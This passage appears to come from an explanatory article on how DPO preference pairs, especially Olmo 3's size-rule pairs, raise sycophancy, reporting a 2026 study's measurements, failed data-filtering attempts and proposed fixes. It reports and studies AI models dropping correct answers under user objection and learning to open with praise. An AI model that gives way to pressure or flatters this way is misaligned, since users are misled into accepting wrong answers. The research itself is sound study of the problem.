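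Borrowing the pairs was easier here because Instella-MoE had also been trained on Olmo 3's demonstrations and its developers wanted the same kind of reasoning model. Their result shows that pairs made for one model can help another with a different design, but it provides little evidence about using them for a different task.

### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

The best-documented side effect of the Olmo 3 preference data is that it makes models more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer. After the model answered correctly, the user objected in one of eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophantic agreement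 rate is the share of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer.

The rate for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and it stayed at about that level through reinforcement learning. To find the source of the increase, Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with each half of the data separately. The rate was 21% with the judged pairs and 38% with the size-rule pairs. The two kinds of pair had averaged 57.4 and 57.6 on the Olmo developers' benchmarks, so those averages would not have revealed the large difference in how the models treat a user who is wrong.

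They then kept the prompts and changed the two models that wrote the responses. Across 15 runs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate ($R^2 = 0.76$). These are some of the runs, all starting from the same SFT model.

| Chosen / rejected writer | Writers' own rates | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
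| No DPO | – | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 32B / Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6% / 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B / Qwen3 32B | 0.6% / 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B / OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B / OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B / Qwen3 4B | 5.3% / 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B / Qwen3 14B | 6.7% / 5.3% | 6.6% |

(The paper's main text gives 35% for the original order of the Qwen3 32B and 0.6B pairs, and its detailed results give 38.1%.)

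The OLMo 2 runs support the explanation well. The smaller OLMo 2 model is more sycophantic than the larger one, and training the student to prefer the smaller model's responses made the student more sycophantic. The runs with Qwen3 14B and 4B are harder to explain. The larger model is slightly less sycophantic, yet preferring its responses doubled the student's rate of sycophancy, while preferring the smaller model's responses halved it, so something else that comes with size must also matter.

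Six of the eleven objections contain an order, such as "Correct yourself" or "Try again." A student that has learned to comply more readily might obey the order without having learned anything about agreeing, which could explain part of the effect of size.

Reversing the labels lowered the rate to 0.6% but did not solve the problem, because it trained the student to write like a very weak model. The student's accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because a fifth of its responses contained no recognisable answer.

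The increase appeared only when the user objected without offering an alternative. When the user named a particular wrong answer, the SFT model already gave way 97.5% of the time, and DPO made no difference. Blank and colleagues also tested only short factual answers, and only students with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Why a contrast passes on every difference

In size-rule pairs, the label records which model wrote a response. According to the formula in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the reward that DPO learns from such labels is the log ratio of a response's probability under the model that wrote the chosen responses to its probability under the model that wrote the rejected ones. The reward therefore measures how typical a response is of one model compared with the other. It reflects quality only to the extent that the models differ in quality, and it reflects every other difference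 between them in the same way.

Suppose a larger model gives exact quantities in 60% of its cooking answers and a smaller one in 40%. The larger model also opens with praise for the question in 10% of its answers, and the smaller one in 1%. If the two habits are independent, giving quantities raises the reward by $\log\frac{0.6/0.4}{0.4/0.6}$, or 0.81, and opening with praise raises it by $\log\frac{0.1/0.9}{0.01/0.99}$, or 2.40. The student gets about three times as much reward for praise as for quantities, although 90% of the chosen answers don't open with praise.

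The ratio also explains how a student can overtake its teacher. Qwen3 32B gave way in only 13.6% of cases, but that was over twenty times as often as Qwen3 0.6B did, and the student ended up giving way in 38.1%. Geng and colleagues saw the same kind of exaggeration when they trained a model on a difference of one bold heading.

SFT on the chosen responses doesn't push the student away from the writer of the rejected ones. In Blank and colleagues' test, it raised the rate to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other preference methods, including KTO and ORPO, raised the rate at least as much as DPO, to between 32% and 45%. The 45% figure is unreliable because that model often failed to give a readable answer. Changing the training method therefore doesn't remove the problem if the new method still contrasts the same two sets of responses.

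The formula applies to each prompt separately, and the Olmo pairs contain almost no conversations in which a user disputes a fact. For sycophancy to spread, the student must have learned from ordinary answers to resemble the larger model in general, including in situations absent from the data. This is plausible because training changes parameters that all prompts share. The experiments show that it happens, but how it happens remains uncertain.

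### Why filtering failed

Longer conversations make up 4% of the Olmo 3 Instruct pairs, and a search for users correcting a fact found 11 examples in the dataset. In those, the user usually had a fair point, and both responses complied. Blank and colleagues also had a language model score how far each response endorsed the user's view. On the surface, the labels discouraged sycophancy. The scores showed agreement in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair accepted a false claim by the user, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

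They next used the model's internal activity to look for harmful pairs. They recorded how this activity on the test questions changed between SFT and DPO, then searched for pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same direction. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 pairs this method ranked highest cut a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but here removing 60,000 had almost no effect.

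Another method selected pairs in which an instruction to yield to social pressure made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on the top 25,000 pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 percentage points over training on 25,000 random ones. With the settings used for Olmo 3, selecting pairs this way made no difference. The method did work on an older preference dataset built differently, so the weak results were not simply a failure of the method.

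The number of pairs mattered more than which pairs were included. Random samples of the size-rule pairs gave rates of 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 33% with 100,000. Each pair seems to carry a little of the difference between the two writers, so there is no small group of bad pairs to remove. Using fewer pairs would reduce the problem, but the student would also learn less of what the developer wanted.

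### Breaking the link between writer and label

The link is weaker when several writers each contribute both chosen and rejected answers. Suppose the larger model in the cooking example wrote 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones, and the smaller model wrote the rest. Then 6.4% of the chosen answers and 4.6% of the rejected ones would open with praise, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 10. The judge must still choose on quality, because a judge that favors praise would restore the difference.

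Tülu 3's preference pairs came from a mixed pool of this kind, with GPT-4o as the judge, and DPO on those pairs lowered the sycophantic agreement rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu prompts but had Qwen3 32B write every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one, the rate rose to 27%. They recommend pairing responses from models with similar rates of sycophancy, which in practice means having a judge select from a large pool. This loses part of the size rule's advantage, since it requires paying for judgements again.

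Matching writers on sycophancy also doesn't protect against other differences between them. The cooking developer can't list every way in which a large and a small model differ, but can test both on a few behaviours that would matter in a kitchen before generating any pairs. For example, the developer might ask each model a question about canning beans, object to a correct answer, and see whether the model changes it. If the larger model abandons correct answers far more often than the smaller one, the developer should expect the trained assistant to do so too, even if no pair in the dataset contains an objection.
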